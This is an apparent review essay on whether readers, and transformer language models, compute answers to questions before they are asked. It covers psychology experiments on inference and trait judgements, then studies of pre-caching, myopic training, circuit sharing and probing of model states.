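*Inference During Reading* (McKoon and Ratcliff, 1992) defends the minimalist hypothesis. It argues that readers without a special goal draw an inference automatically only if they need it to connect nearby parts of the text, such as working out who "she" refers to, or if the information comes to mind quickly and easily.

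In *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension*, Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994) argue for a constructionist theory, in which readers try to explain why things happen and to make sense of the story as a whole. Readers should therefore routinely infer the causes of events, the larger goals behind characters' actions, and how characters feel. If a man in a story buys a rope and a ladder, readers should try to work out what he is planning, even when each sentence follows naturally from the one before.

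Constructionists and minimalists differ most clearly over whether readers use information from much earlier in a text when the nearby sentences already make sense. Albrecht and O'Brien (1993), in *Updating a Mental Model*, tested this with a story about a woman called Mary. Some readers learned early on that she was a strict vegetarian. When Mary ordered a cheeseburger several sentences later, these readers slowed down, although the order fitted the sentences just before it. This favours the constructionists, but a minimalist can reply that "cheeseburger" easily brings "vegetarian" to mind. That reply is hard to refute without an independent measure of how easily information comes to mind.

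For questions nobody has asked, the two sides' agreement matters at least as much as their disagreement. Neither side expects readers to routinely predict what happens next or fill in incidental details, such as the tool someone used, because a story allows too many such conclusions and many would be wrong. The break-even rule would suggest the same.

The actress example comes from McKoon and Ratcliff's earlier *Inferences About Predictable Events* (1986). After reading the text, people saw the word "dead" and had to say quickly whether it had appeared. It hadn't, but inferring the death should make this harder to say. Readers of the actress text did make more errors or take longer than readers of a control text with many of the same words but no fatal fall. The effect was strong when a word from the story, such as "actress", came just before "dead", and weak or absent after a neutral word.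 McKoon and Ratcliff concluded that readers had inferred something vague, perhaps that something bad had happened, without specifically inferring her death.

Murray, Klin and Myers found better evidence of specific predictions in *Forward Inferences in Narrative Text* (1993) when the text strongly pointed to one outcome and had just drawn attention to it. In *Coherence Threshold and the Continuity of Processing* (2016), O'Brien and Cook describe comprehension as overlapping processes that bring related information to mind, connect it to the text and check whether it fits. Readers can move on once the text makes enough sense to them, while these processes are still running. Whether an experiment detects an inference could then depend on how soon the test comes, which makes the dispute less of a yes-or-no matter.

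Readers also anticipate upcoming words, though this differs from answering an unasked question, and the evidence that they predict specific words is mixed. *Probabilistic Word Pre-activation During Language Comprehension* (DeLong, Urbach and Kutas, 2005) reported that the brain's response to "a" or "an" depended on how strongly readers expected a noun such as "kite" to follow. *Large-scale Replication Study Reveals a Limit on Probabilistic Prediction in Language Comprehension* (Nieuwland and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories and did not find this effect for "a" or "an", but did confirm that expected nouns are easier to process when they appear.

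### Unasked judgements about people

People may draw conclusions about other people more readily than they predict events. Winter and Uleman (1984), in *When Are Social Judgments Made?*, asked volunteers to memorize sentences that implied a personality trait without naming it. One described a librarian carrying an old woman's groceries across the street. When the volunteers then tried to recall the sentences, the hint "helpful" worked about as well as words strongly associated with parts of the sentence, such as "books" for the librarian. Few volunteers remembered thinking about anyone's personality.

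Winter and Uleman relied on the principle from memory research that a hint works when it matches something a person stored along with the material. If "helpful" helps a volunteer recall the sentence, the volunteer probably thought of helpfulness while reading it. They called this a spontaneous trait inference. *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (Bott et al., 2024) combined dozens of later studies and found a clear effect overall.

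A reader can think of the word "helpful" without concluding that the librarian is helpful. Skowronski, Carlston and colleagues (1998), in *Spontaneous Trait Transference*, found that people who describe someone else's cruelty come to seem a little cruel themselves. Nobody would reach that conclusion by reasoning, so the trait seems to become associated with whoever is present. Todorov and Uleman (2002), in *Spontaneous Trait Inferences Are Bound to Actors' Faces*, showed people faces alongside descriptions of behaviour. People later thought they had read trait words that the descriptions had only implied, and they made this mistake more often when the word appeared with the face of the person described than with another familiar face. Association could produce some of these errors, but their link to the right person suggests that it isn't the whole explanation.

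A judgement about a person can also draw on many facts. In *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment Depends on Whether the Judgment Task Is Memory-Based or On-Line*, Hastie and Park (1986) distinguish two ways of forming such a judgement. In an on-line judgement, people form an opinion as the information comes in and update it with each new fact. In a memory-based judgement, they form the opinion only when they need it, from whatever they can still remember.

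Suppose someone hears five good things and five bad things about a job candidate, and a day later can recall four of the good ones and one of the bad ones. If they judge the candidate from memory, they will probably be favourable. But if they formed their opinion while listening, it may well be balanced, because forgetting the facts afterwards doesn't change it. So across many people, the facts they recall should predict memory-based judgements much better than on-line judgements, which are formed while listening.

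Hastie and Park tested this by playing volunteers a conversation and asking how suitable one of the speakers was for a job as a computer programmer. When the question came as a surprise, people's judgements were clearly related to the balance of points they recalled for and against the speaker. The relation was much weaker among those who knew the question while they listened, so the surprised listeners seem not to have had an answer ready.

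The correlation isn't a perfect guide. Someone who formed a favourable opinion early may later find it easier to recall favourable facts, which would make an on-line judgement look memory-based. People may also form general impressions on-line without forming an opinion on a specific question. A listener could decide that a speaker is pleasant and not think about programming jobs at all.

People differ in how readily they form opinions without being asked. Tormala and Petty (2001), in *On-Line Versus Memory-Based Processing*, found that people who like to evaluate things tend to form judgements as they go, while those who don't are more likely to wait until they need to. Kim and Garrett (2012), in *On-line and Memory-based*, found that voters' opinions of candidates reflect both processes.

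### When the test prompts the inference

In nearly all of these experiments, the researcher has to ask something, and the question can prompt the inference it was meant to detect. A volunteer who agrees that the actress is dead may have worked it out while reading or only when asked.

Corbett and Dosher (1978), in *Instrument Inferences in Sentence Encoding*, showed that a recall test can be misleading about what readers infer. Earlier researchers had found that the hint "scissors" helps people recall a sentence about someone cutting out an article, even when the sentence doesn't mention scissors. They took this as evidence that readers had inferred the scissors. But Corbett and Dosher found that the hint also worked when the sentence said the person had used a razor blade, which left readers no reason to infer scissors. More likely, the hint made them think of things people do with scissors,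 and this reminded them of the sentence.

The same objection applies to Winter and Uleman's hints. The word "helpful" could make people think of typical helpful acts, such as carrying someone's shopping, and so remind them of the librarian. Researchers have therefore devised tests that make it harder for people to produce the effect during the test itself.

One approach is to use a task in which making the inference hurts performance. In McKoon and Ratcliff's experiment, people did best if they could reject "dead" at once, so they had no reason to consider whether it fitted the story. *On-Line Evidence for Spontaneous Trait Inferences at Encoding* (Uleman, Hon and colleagues, 1996) used the same method for traits. People found it harder to say that a trait word had not appeared in a sentence when the sentence implied it. This rules out the possibility that people were deliberately looking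 for inferences, but they may still notice that a word fits before they can reject it.

In one text from *Assessing the Occurrence of Elaborative Inferences* (Potts, Keenan and Golding, 1988), an angry husband throws a delicate vase against a wall. People recognized "broke" as a real word faster after this text than after a control text. Potts and colleagues suspected that people were comparing the word with the story, since a word that fits is probably a real one. They therefore had people read the word aloud, a task in which fit should matter less, and the advantage disappeared. It returned when the text went on to mention the cost of replacing the vase, which makes sense only if the vase broke. Readers thus seem to have inferred that the vase broke when they needed this to understand the next sentence, but not when it could only have helped them predict what came next.

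Carlston and Skowronski (1994), in *Savings in the Relearning of Trait Information*, showed people photographs with descriptions of behaviour, and later had them learn pairs of photographs and trait words, without ever asking for a judgement. People learned a pair more easily when the behaviour described with that photograph had implied the trait, even when they could not recall the behaviour. This is difficult to explain as an inference made during the later task, because someone who has forgotten the behaviour can't infer much from it.

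Measuring reading times avoids the need for a test. In the story about Mary, nobody asked whether vegetarians eat cheeseburgers, and the only measure was how long people took to read the sentence about her order. But that sentence can itself prompt readers to compare the order with her diet. The slowdown shows that they made the connection when they reached the sentence, but it does not show whether they had already worked out what she would refuse to eat.

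Correct answers can also come from guessing well. In *Statistical Regularities Do Not Facilitate Encoding but Induce Biased Guessing*, people located a letter on 320 trials, and the letter was the same colour on 70% of them. On the next trial, they were unexpectedly asked for its colour. The regularity had not helped them store the letter's colour, but they had learned which colour to guess. To distinguish such guessing from memory, researchers need trials on which the usual answer is wrong, because when it is right, both lead to the same answer.

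There is good evidence that, without being asked, people infer other people's traits and make the inferences they need to follow a text. The evidence that they also make specific predictions is weaker, and results that appear to show this have often depended on the test used.

### What carries over to language models

The finding about orienting tasks probably applies best to language models. People's memory of each word depended on what the task made them do with it. A language model's main task is prediction, so its states should mostly contain information that helps it predict. An instruction before the text can affect what the model computes, much as the request to rate pleasantness affected what people remembered.

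Surprise questions are easier to arrange for a model than for a person, who will expect the question after the first time. Liu and colleagues switched to a different task for their brain-stimulation experiments partly for this reason. Researchers can give a model the same text a thousand times with a different question after each copy. As long as the model's weights don't change and each copy starts a new context, earlier questions can't affect how it processes the text. The causal mask also prevents the question that follows the text from changing what the model stored while reading it.

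A person who waits to be asked may have forgotten half the evidence by then, which is a good reason to form an opinion early. A transformer keeps a state for every token in its context, so the 14 and the 23 are still there when the question comes, however much text lies in between. The model may fail to find them in a long text, but it has less need than a person to add them early. The main benefit of doing so is probably that it needs fewer layers after the question. Some models can lose evidence, either because certain layers can look back only a fixed distance or because the model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Such models may have more reason to summarize as they go.

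A model that gives a wrong answer may still have computed the right one and failed to retrieve it. Researchers can look for the result with a probe instead, but the inference may still happen only at test, because the probe itself may compute the result.

Hastie and Park's method needs more adaptation, since it relies on people forgetting different facts. With a transformer, researchers would have to cause the forgetting themselves. They could give a model ten facts about a job candidate, followed by some unrelated sentences and a question about the candidate. They could then block attention from the question and all later tokens to the facts, but not to the unrelated sentences. If the answer still reflected all ten facts, the model must have stored information about them in its states at the unrelated sentences, before the question arrived. That information could be a judgement of the candidate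 or copies of the facts.

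## Why training produces computation that the next word does not need

At the end of the ticket sentence, training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, usually something like "The" or a line break, and not for computing that the shop sold 37 tickets. If the model's state at the full stop contains the total anyway, some part of training must have caused this. Researchers have found three ways this can happen, and only one depends on whether the total is likely to be useful later.

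### How a later word can change an earlier state

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what its layers compute. Training adjusts them using the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate the training signals, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position has its own copy of the weights. If ℓ(j) is the loss at position j, and ∇(i) ℓ(j) is the part of its gradient that comes from the copy at position i, the full gradient is

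∇L = sum of ∇(i) ℓ(j) over all positions i and all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i train each position to predict the next token. The terms with j > i train it to help with later predictions, because later positions read its state through attention. Suppose that in many texts, two sales figures are followed by "How many in total?" and the answer. The gradient from the loss on the answer then reaches the full stop after the figures, even though the total doesn't help predict the word right after that full stop.

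Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when a model computes a feature at one token because training rewarded its use at later tokens. Their alternative explanation is breadcrumbs, features that help with the current prediction and happen to help with later ones too. For example, computing that 23 is more than 14 might help a model predict that the next sentence begins "Business picked up". The model has then already made the comparison if someone asks which part of the day had more sales.

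### Blocking the signal from later words

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues devised myopic training, which removes the terms with j > i. A myopic model can still use the states at earlier positions, but the loss at a later position can't change how the model computes those states. The myopia gap is a myopic model's loss minus the loss of an ordinarily trained model.

The first experiment used a task that makes preparation valuable. At each position, a two-layer model receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions if the switch is on. Computing ten sines in one layer is hard, but a model can compute one sine at each position and add them up when the switch comes on. Turning on the switch is like asking a question after the model has read the material.

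In the most extreme version, the switch was on at only 1% of positions, so about 90% of the sines were never needed. The ordinary model learned to compute them anyway. Its loss, scaled by how often the switch was on, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. After the first layer, linear probes could read the sine of the current number. The probes could not have computed it from x, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relation to x. So training can produce a computation that usually goes to waste, as the break-even rule allows when working ahead does little harm and waiting does a lot.

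Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% of products right and the myopic model got 26%. The researchers also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so any useful computation the model does there must help with later predictions. Padding to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model's accuracy, but the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues think the longer input also made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits.

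The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens, with these losses:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model typically gives the right token about 13% more probability than the myopic model does. But earlier tokens reduce the loss by 2.05 in total, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit without any training to prepare for later positions. Most of what the ordinary model uses from earlier positions therefore seems to be breadcrumbs.

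Wu and colleagues also estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens a model's prediction of the next one. They trained another model to predict only the next token, using the finished ordinary model's states for earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparation worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions only slightly.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. The researchers had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from finished Pythia models and continued with either ordinary or myopic training. The measured gap could be too small if the myopic models kept some preparation from their original training, or too large if they needed longer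 to recover from the change in training. All the texts were 64 tokens long, so the experiment can't show how much preparation helps over a long document.

### Features that spill over from elsewhere

A myopic model might still add 14 and 23 at the full stop. Texts such as "14 + 23 =" train the model's weights to add, and the model uses the same weights at the full stop. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing, in which weights that compute a feature where it is needed also compute it at other positions.

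They split the gradient into three parts for any chosen state, such as the one at the full stop after layer 10. Let i be the position of that state, and let ∇ℓ(j) be the gradient of the loss at position j. Let ∇ℓ*(j) be the same gradient when no signal can pass back through the chosen state. Then

∇L = direct + pre-cached + shared

- direct = ∇ℓ(i) − ∇ℓ*(i)
- pre-cached = sum over j ≠ i of [∇ℓ(j) − ∇ℓ*(j)]
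- shared = sum over all j of ∇ℓ*(j)

Subtracting ∇ℓ* leaves only the signal that passes through the chosen state. The direct part of this signal comes from the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from later tokens. The shared part doesn't pass through the state, but it changes the weights that compute the state. The three parts add up to the whole gradient because the starred terms cancel.

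"Pre-cached" is used more broadly here than by Wu and colleagues. A feature that helps predict both the next token and later ones gets a direct signal and a pre-cached one, although Wu and colleagues would call such a feature a breadcrumb. The clearest cases of pre-caching are features that are useless for the next token, meaning a perfect next-token predictor could do without them.

Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on two small tasks. In the first, each sequence began with ten random tokens, followed by ten more drawn from whichever of those had appeared most often. In the second, the later tokens were those that had most often followed the token "A". A model can't predict the first ten tokens in either task, so keeping count while processing them, or noting that the previous token was "A", doesn't help it predict the next one.

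The researchers blocked pre-caching with myopic training, and blocked circuit sharing by giving the model one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. Probes recovered the useless features least reliably when both were blocked, and more reliably when either was allowed. Models without pre-caching also failed to learn the second task properly, predicting the first output token correctly 76% of the time, compared with at least 99% for the others. That task takes two steps of attention, and without pre-caching nothing trains the model to do the first step in preparation for the second.

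### The Othello board

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board, where a player captures the opponent's tiles by trapping them between tiles of their own. Researchers have trained transformers on lists of moves from random games and found that probes can recover the position of the tiles from the models' internal states. The lists don't show the board, but working out which moves are legal requires information about who holds many of the squares. Some tiles could change sides without affecting which moves are legal next.

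Rofin and colleagues found that a six-layer Othello model represents these irrelevant squares too, though less well than the relevant ones, and that the difference grows in deeper layers. To find out why it represents them at all, they trained the model once and fitted probes to the result. They then repeated the training exactly, with the same starting weights and the same games in the same order. At every step, they compared the reading of each probe with its reading in the finished model:

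mismatch = ½ × (reading now − reading in the finished model)²

The influence of each part of the gradient is the amount by which it reduced this mismatch, added up over training. The 95% confidence intervals were:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
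| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For the irrelevant squares, the direct influence could be zero, while the pre-cached and shared influences are both positive. The pre-caching is explained by the fact that a tile that doesn't matter now may matter two moves later. The shared influence is probably larger than the pre-cached one, since its interval is centred on about 6.4, compared with 1.8. The model therefore seems to track irrelevant squares mainly because the weights that do so are useful at other points in the game.

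This is the most detailed evidence so far on where a useless feature comes from, but it is from a single training run. The researchers measured influence for only the 16 central squares and at every fourth turn, and the results varied considerably during a game. Othello is also an unusually favourable case for circuit sharing, because every square follows the same rules and almost any tile can soon matter. Most sentences that contain two numbers, by contrast, can be completed without adding them.

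### Stories and code

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Probes could detect parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple grammar doesn't seem to need pre-caching. The feature for how far through the original story a token came did depend on pre-caching. The models saw only 64-token extracts, so they had to infer this position from the content. In the two middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than the direct signal did.

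The gap of 0.76 is six times the gap Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. If pre-caching grows with size, GPT-2 should have the larger gap, since it is a far larger model. Depth may partly explain the difference, because a four-layer model has less room to do the work late. The two teams also blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues blocked it at the earlier state, so training could still improve how later positions read that state. Rofin and colleagues blocked it after the model had computed the keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to find and copy information. This also stops later losses from training the weights that produce those vectors for earlier tokens. The larger gap may therefore reflect poorer reading of earlier states as well as the loss of preparation.

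Repeating the training of a large model to trace its features would be very expensive. For Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters in the version they used, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from the finished model and compared the effects on its predictions:

Q(w) = total change in predictions after the next token ÷ change in the prediction of the next token

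Here w is the feature's direction in the residual stream. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into many simpler components, and the analysis covers the ten tokens after each one. A feature with a Q of 0.1 mostly affects the next token, while one with a Q of 100 has almost all its effect on later tokens.

Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700 across the 14,565 features analysed. The features at both extremes mostly concerned code or other formal text. The feature with the highest Q responded to class and method definitions in programs, and others near the top responded to control flow, software licences and colons. Features near the bottom responded to HTML code that loads scripts and to the word "An", which narrows down the next word but gives little information about the text after it. Q varied more among formal features, where one standard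 deviation was a factor of about 5.1, than among the others, where it was 3.4.

It makes sense that code would need preparation, since the start of a class definition affects what can come many lines later. Gemma also wrote more code and punctuation when the researchers strengthened features with a high Q. However, Q describes only the finished model, so it is weaker evidence than the Othello experiment about why a feature developed. Another language model also classified the features as formal or not, using automatically written descriptions.

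### Do prepared features predict later words?

Researchers had already found that a linear map can predict, with some success, words several tokens ahead from a single internal state. Pre-caching seemed a natural explanation. If it is the right one, the map should rely most on the features with a high Q.

Rofin and colleagues found the opposite when they trained such maps for Gemma 2 to predict up to five tokens beyond the next one. They measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the map used, and features with a higher Q matched less closely at every distance tested. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation, in which a state helps to predict later words mainly because similar features are useful for predicting neighbouring words, not because the model has planned ahead.

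A feature can have a high Q, meaning that removing it changes later predictions a lot, without pointing to any particular later word. For example, a feature for being inside a class definition might be essential for interpreting the next few symbols but barely help to predict the fifth. Similarly, the 37 at the full stop would determine the answer if someone asks for the total, but would barely help to predict the fifth word if nobody has asked. It would therefore be of little use to the linear map, even if the model had computed it purely for later questions. The result is thus evidence against pre-caching as the main reason why later words are predictable, but much weaker evidence about how often models prepare answers.

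The correlation is also compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that the myopia gap grows with model size. The gap measures how much worse a model predicts when it isn't trained to prepare for later words, whereas the correlation concerns which features carry forecasts of specific words. Gemma 2 is about as large as the biggest Pythia model, so size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A larger model could prepare more in ways a linear map can't read, while most of the readable forecasts remain breadcrumbs.

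Newer evidence confirms that preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one compete for space. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer an extra slot after every token. The original slot stores information for later positions, and the extra slot, which only nearby positions can read, predicts the next token. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

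The growth in the benefit seems to come from the additional computation, not from stronger competition in larger models. Monea and colleagues also trained models that had the extra slot but used it for both jobs. Separating the jobs improved on these models by about 0.02 at every size, so the competition is real, but there is no sign here that it gets stronger with size.

Developers can also train a model to predict several tokens ahead, which directly encourages it to prepare for later tokens. *LightMTP* (2026) measures the tradeoff by dividing the harm to next-token prediction by the improvement in predicting later tokens. Beyond a certain point, better anticipation made next-token prediction worse, at least at the size tested. The best version's ratio was about a hundredth of that of two other methods, so the tradeoff depends heavily on how a model learns to look ahead.

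### Three reasons to find a 37

The model may therefore have computed a total at the full stop because doing so often helps predict later words (pre-caching), because it helps predict the next word (breadcrumbs), or because weights that add numbers elsewhere also add them here (circuit sharing). More than one of these causes may apply.

Only pre-caching fits the resource-rational account directly. If it is the cause, the model should compute the total more often when questions about totals are more common in the training data. A breadcrumb already helps predict the next word, so it can help with a later question however rare that question is. With circuit sharing, the result may never be useful at that position. Training would remove it if it did enough harm to the next prediction, but the model would then have to learn when not to add, and that may do more harm than computing the unneeded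 sum.

Circuit sharing complicates the proposed test of the break-even rule, which compares a model trained mostly on questions about totals with one trained mostly on questions about differences. The first model would have had far more practice at adding after the question, and circuit sharing could lead it to add at the figures too, even without pre-caching. To separate the explanations, researchers could train a myopic version of each model. Any total or difference that a myopic model computes at the figures must come from breadcrumbs or circuit sharing. If the ordinary models compute the results needed for their questions at the figures and the myopic ones do not, pre-caching is the better explanation. The myopic models would have to answer reasonably well for this comparison to work, since otherwise they might never learn to add.

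### What training on questions and answers might add

After initial training on large amounts of text, developers train chatbots on prompts paired with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users will write. Other post-training methods do the same.

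This removes the direct part of the gradient from every prompt position except the last, which predicts the first token of the response. The state at the full stop is then no longer trained to predict the next word of the prompt. It can change only through pre-caching for the response or as a side effect of weight changes made for other positions. Since a request almost always accompanies the material in this kind of training, preparation should also be useful more often than in ordinary text. Instruction tuning might therefore increase unrequested computation. But it uses far less text than the initial training, so it may mostly use features the model already has.

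The closest experiment is in *Physics of Language Models*, where Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem describes how quantities depend on each other and comes with a question and a solution that contains only the necessary steps. After the description but before the question, probes could detect with about 99% accuracy whether one quantity depended on another, even for quantities that the answer didn't need. The researchers concluded that the model learns a skill beyond what its training data requires.

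The solutions may not require these dependencies, but training could reward the model for computing them in advance, which would be pre-caching. Any quantity might be the one in the question, and a model that has already computed the dependencies can choose its first step sooner. However, the probe's accuracy was still about 98% or higher in models that were given the question before the description. Preparing for other questions would not have helped those models, so the remaining explanations are circuit sharing and the probe itself. For the probe, Ye and colleagues added the names of the two quantities after the description and had the model process them. Adding the names partly gives the model the question, so it could have computed the answer only then.

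Two other studies compared models trained in different ways, but neither tested whether models compute answers to questions they have yet to receive. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) varied how much prompt tokens count towards the loss in five language models. The models performed best with a low to moderate weight, but the study did not measure their states at the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared Qwen-3 models with and without instruction tuning on two tasks where a word depends on what the model will write next. The untuned models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", and the tuned ones were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when this depended on a calculation. Each version seemed to do better at what it had practised.

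In *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier paper in the same series as Ye and colleagues' work, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) show that the timing of question training can matter a great deal. When they mixed questions about half the people in a set of invented biographies into the initial training, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. When they introduced the questions only after the initial training, the model answered poorly unless it had seen the biographies in varied forms. The model learned these facts in training and stores them in its weights, so the result may not apply to text in the prompt.

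Nobody seems to have tested directly whether training on questions makes a model compute more at context positions. Researchers could give two copies of one model the same instruction tuning, but count the prompt's tokens in the loss for only one. If removing the loss on prompt tokens lets the model use its states there to prepare for later questions, the copy trained without that loss should more often have computed the total at the full stop.

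## What can be read from a text before its question arrives

If a model judges a text before being asked to, a probe may be able to read that judgment from the model's states at the text's tokens. Two studies from 2026 looked for such information, and their results seem to conflict. Waldis and colleagues found that these states contain nearly the same information about a text's grammar or plausibility whether the instruction to judge it comes before or after the text. Tang and colleagues gave models descriptions of objects moving between boxes and found little sign that the models keep track of what is in every box as they read.

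### Judging a text while reading it

Waldis and colleagues used 5,000 short texts for each of five yes-or-no judgements:

- Grammar: "The patients care for Adam" is acceptable, but "The patient care for Adam" is not.
- Stereotypes: a text about someone carrying a couch may or may not rely on one.
- Coherence: a statement may or may not contradict itself.
- World knowledge: if Ali is 35 years older than Wei, Ali could be Wei's parent but not Wei's child.
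- Belief tracking: someone moves a banana to a green basket, and the last sentence places it either there or in a red cupboard.

The researchers put the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples. When the instruction came after the text, the text's tokens were context positions. At each layer, the researchers averaged the states at the text's tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the right answer from the average. They did the same for the tokens of the model's output.

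The accuracy of the text probes, averaged over the five tasks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way between the three kinds of prompt. For output tokens, it varied by up to 2.2 points. The probes did much better than control probes trained on arbitrary labels, so their accuracy wasn't stable just because they had found nothing. They also mostly classified each text the same way whichever prompt came with it. Nearly everything a linear probe can detect about these judgements is therefore present without a request.

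Waldis and colleagues also put the instruction first and then blocked attention to it. When they blocked it only for the text's tokens, the text probes lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the models' own answers lost 4.0. When they blocked it for every later token, the text probes again lost 0.8 points and the output probes lost 3.0, but the answers lost 58.0. The answers' accuracy fell from about 66% to about 8%, and guessing yes or no would give 50%, so the models must often have written something other than yes or no. Because this explains part of the drop, the researchers treat the 58 points as an upper limit on how much accuracy the answers lost because the models lacked information about the task.

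The effect averaged 4 points but varied widely between tasks. Preventing the text's tokens from attending to the instruction lowered scores by 13 points on grammar but raised them by 6 on belief tracking. An early instruction can therefore help or hurt the answer while barely changing what the probes decode from the text.

The information at the text's tokens also poorly predicts the model's answers. Across models, tasks and prompts, its rank correlation with answer accuracy was −0.15, compared with 0.62 for the information at output tokens. For individual texts, the correlation was positive but weak in every task, from 0.15 for belief tracking to 0.37 for grammar. In many cases the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong. These judgements are therefore decodable, the second of the four grades of evidence, but these results give little evidence that later steps use them.

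Larger models had more of this information. From the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to the largest, it grew by 30% at the text's tokens and 46% at the output tokens. For OLMo-2, the figures were 20% and 30%. This fits the prediction that wider models should do more work in advance, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because larger models are also better at these judgements in general.

Instruction-tuned models had much more information at the output tokens than untuned models did. At the text's tokens the two had similar information, with slightly more in the upper layers of the tuned models. For these five judgements, there is no sign that leaving the prompt out of the loss has a large effect, though in theory it could encourage a model to use its states at the text's tokens to prepare for the output. The comparison is an imperfect test because the instruction came before the text in every prompt.

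### What is in the boxes

Tang and colleagues tested answers that are harder to work out. Their texts describe seven boxes. For example, Box 1 starts with a peach, then someone adds a watch and moves an apple there from Box 0. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name all three objects.

Two sets of probes on CodeLlama-13B's state at the final "the" produced the accuracies near 0.9 for the queried box and below 0.3 for all seven. These accuracies cover only objects that the text mentioned. Each set had one probe for each of 100 possible objects. Local probes predicted only whether the object was in the queried box, while global probes predicted one of eight answers (the seven boxes and "not present").

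The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because guessing gets one answer in eight right on the global question and one in two on the local question. A simple correction is

(accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

This gives at most 0.2 for the global probes and about 0.8 for the local ones, so the gap remains. But one in two is too low a baseline for the local probes. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right about six times in seven, an accuracy of 0.86, which is only slightly below the local probes' 0.9.

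Tang and colleagues address this problem in an appendix by reporting recall, the share of the objects in the box that the probe found, and precision, the share of the objects it placed in the box that were there. The appendix also has a better test of unrequested computation. The final "the" isn't a context position, because it comes after the prompt has named a box. The researchers therefore trained more probes at the box number in each change, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", to identify what that box contained by then.

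| Model and position | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in a change | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in a change | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" of the query | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Right after a box changes, the probe's precision was 13%, so about seven of every eight objects it placed in the box were not there. Accuracy alone would make it seem that CodeLlama already has the box's contents ready at that point. The probe did much better at the final "the", though not nearly as well as one would expect from the 0.9 figure.

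The test at the box numbers is weak because the researchers probed only the last layer, which they chose because the probes at "the" worked best in the final layers. The model cannot use what the last layer adds when it processes later tokens. If it works out a box's contents in advance, the result should be in the middle layers and may have faded by the last one. Probing the middle layers at the same tokens would be a more convincing test.

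The models were also not very good at the task. When they had to continue the text without instructions or examples, CodeLlama named the exact contents of non-empty boxes at most 28.5% of the time, depending on how many changes affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B managed at most about 56% with empty boxes included, and up to about 75% when the prompt added instructions. With two solved examples, it got 91% right after a single change. The probes used prompts without examples, and examples may change how a model processes a text as well as its accuracy. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) links examples to whether models use the structure they have picked up from a text. It also sets a stricter standard for a world model. A linear probe must be able to recover the structure, and disturbing the structure must spoil the predictions that depend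 on it.

### Collecting the answer when the query comes

Tang and colleagues also traced how CodeLlama finds an object that someone has put in a box. The work is done by four groups of attention heads, the separate units within each attention step. For the watch in Box 1, they act in this order:

1. At the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", heads in the early layers record where in the text the object appears.
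2. At the "1" in the query, heads in the middle layers look back to the earlier "1" and copy that location.
3. At the final "the", other middle-layer heads fetch the location from the query's "1".
4. In later layers, heads at the final "the" go to that location and copy the word "watch".

Only the first step can happen before the query. That step stores a pointer to the watch but does not compute what else is in the box.

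Removing an object works differently. When the text says to remove the jar, the model marks the jar as removed, and this mark later makes the model less likely to name the jar. A probe could read the mark while the model was still processing that instruction. When the researchers erased the mark from the state at "jar", the model listed the jar again, so the model uses the mark. This small, unrequested computation meets the strictest of the four grades.

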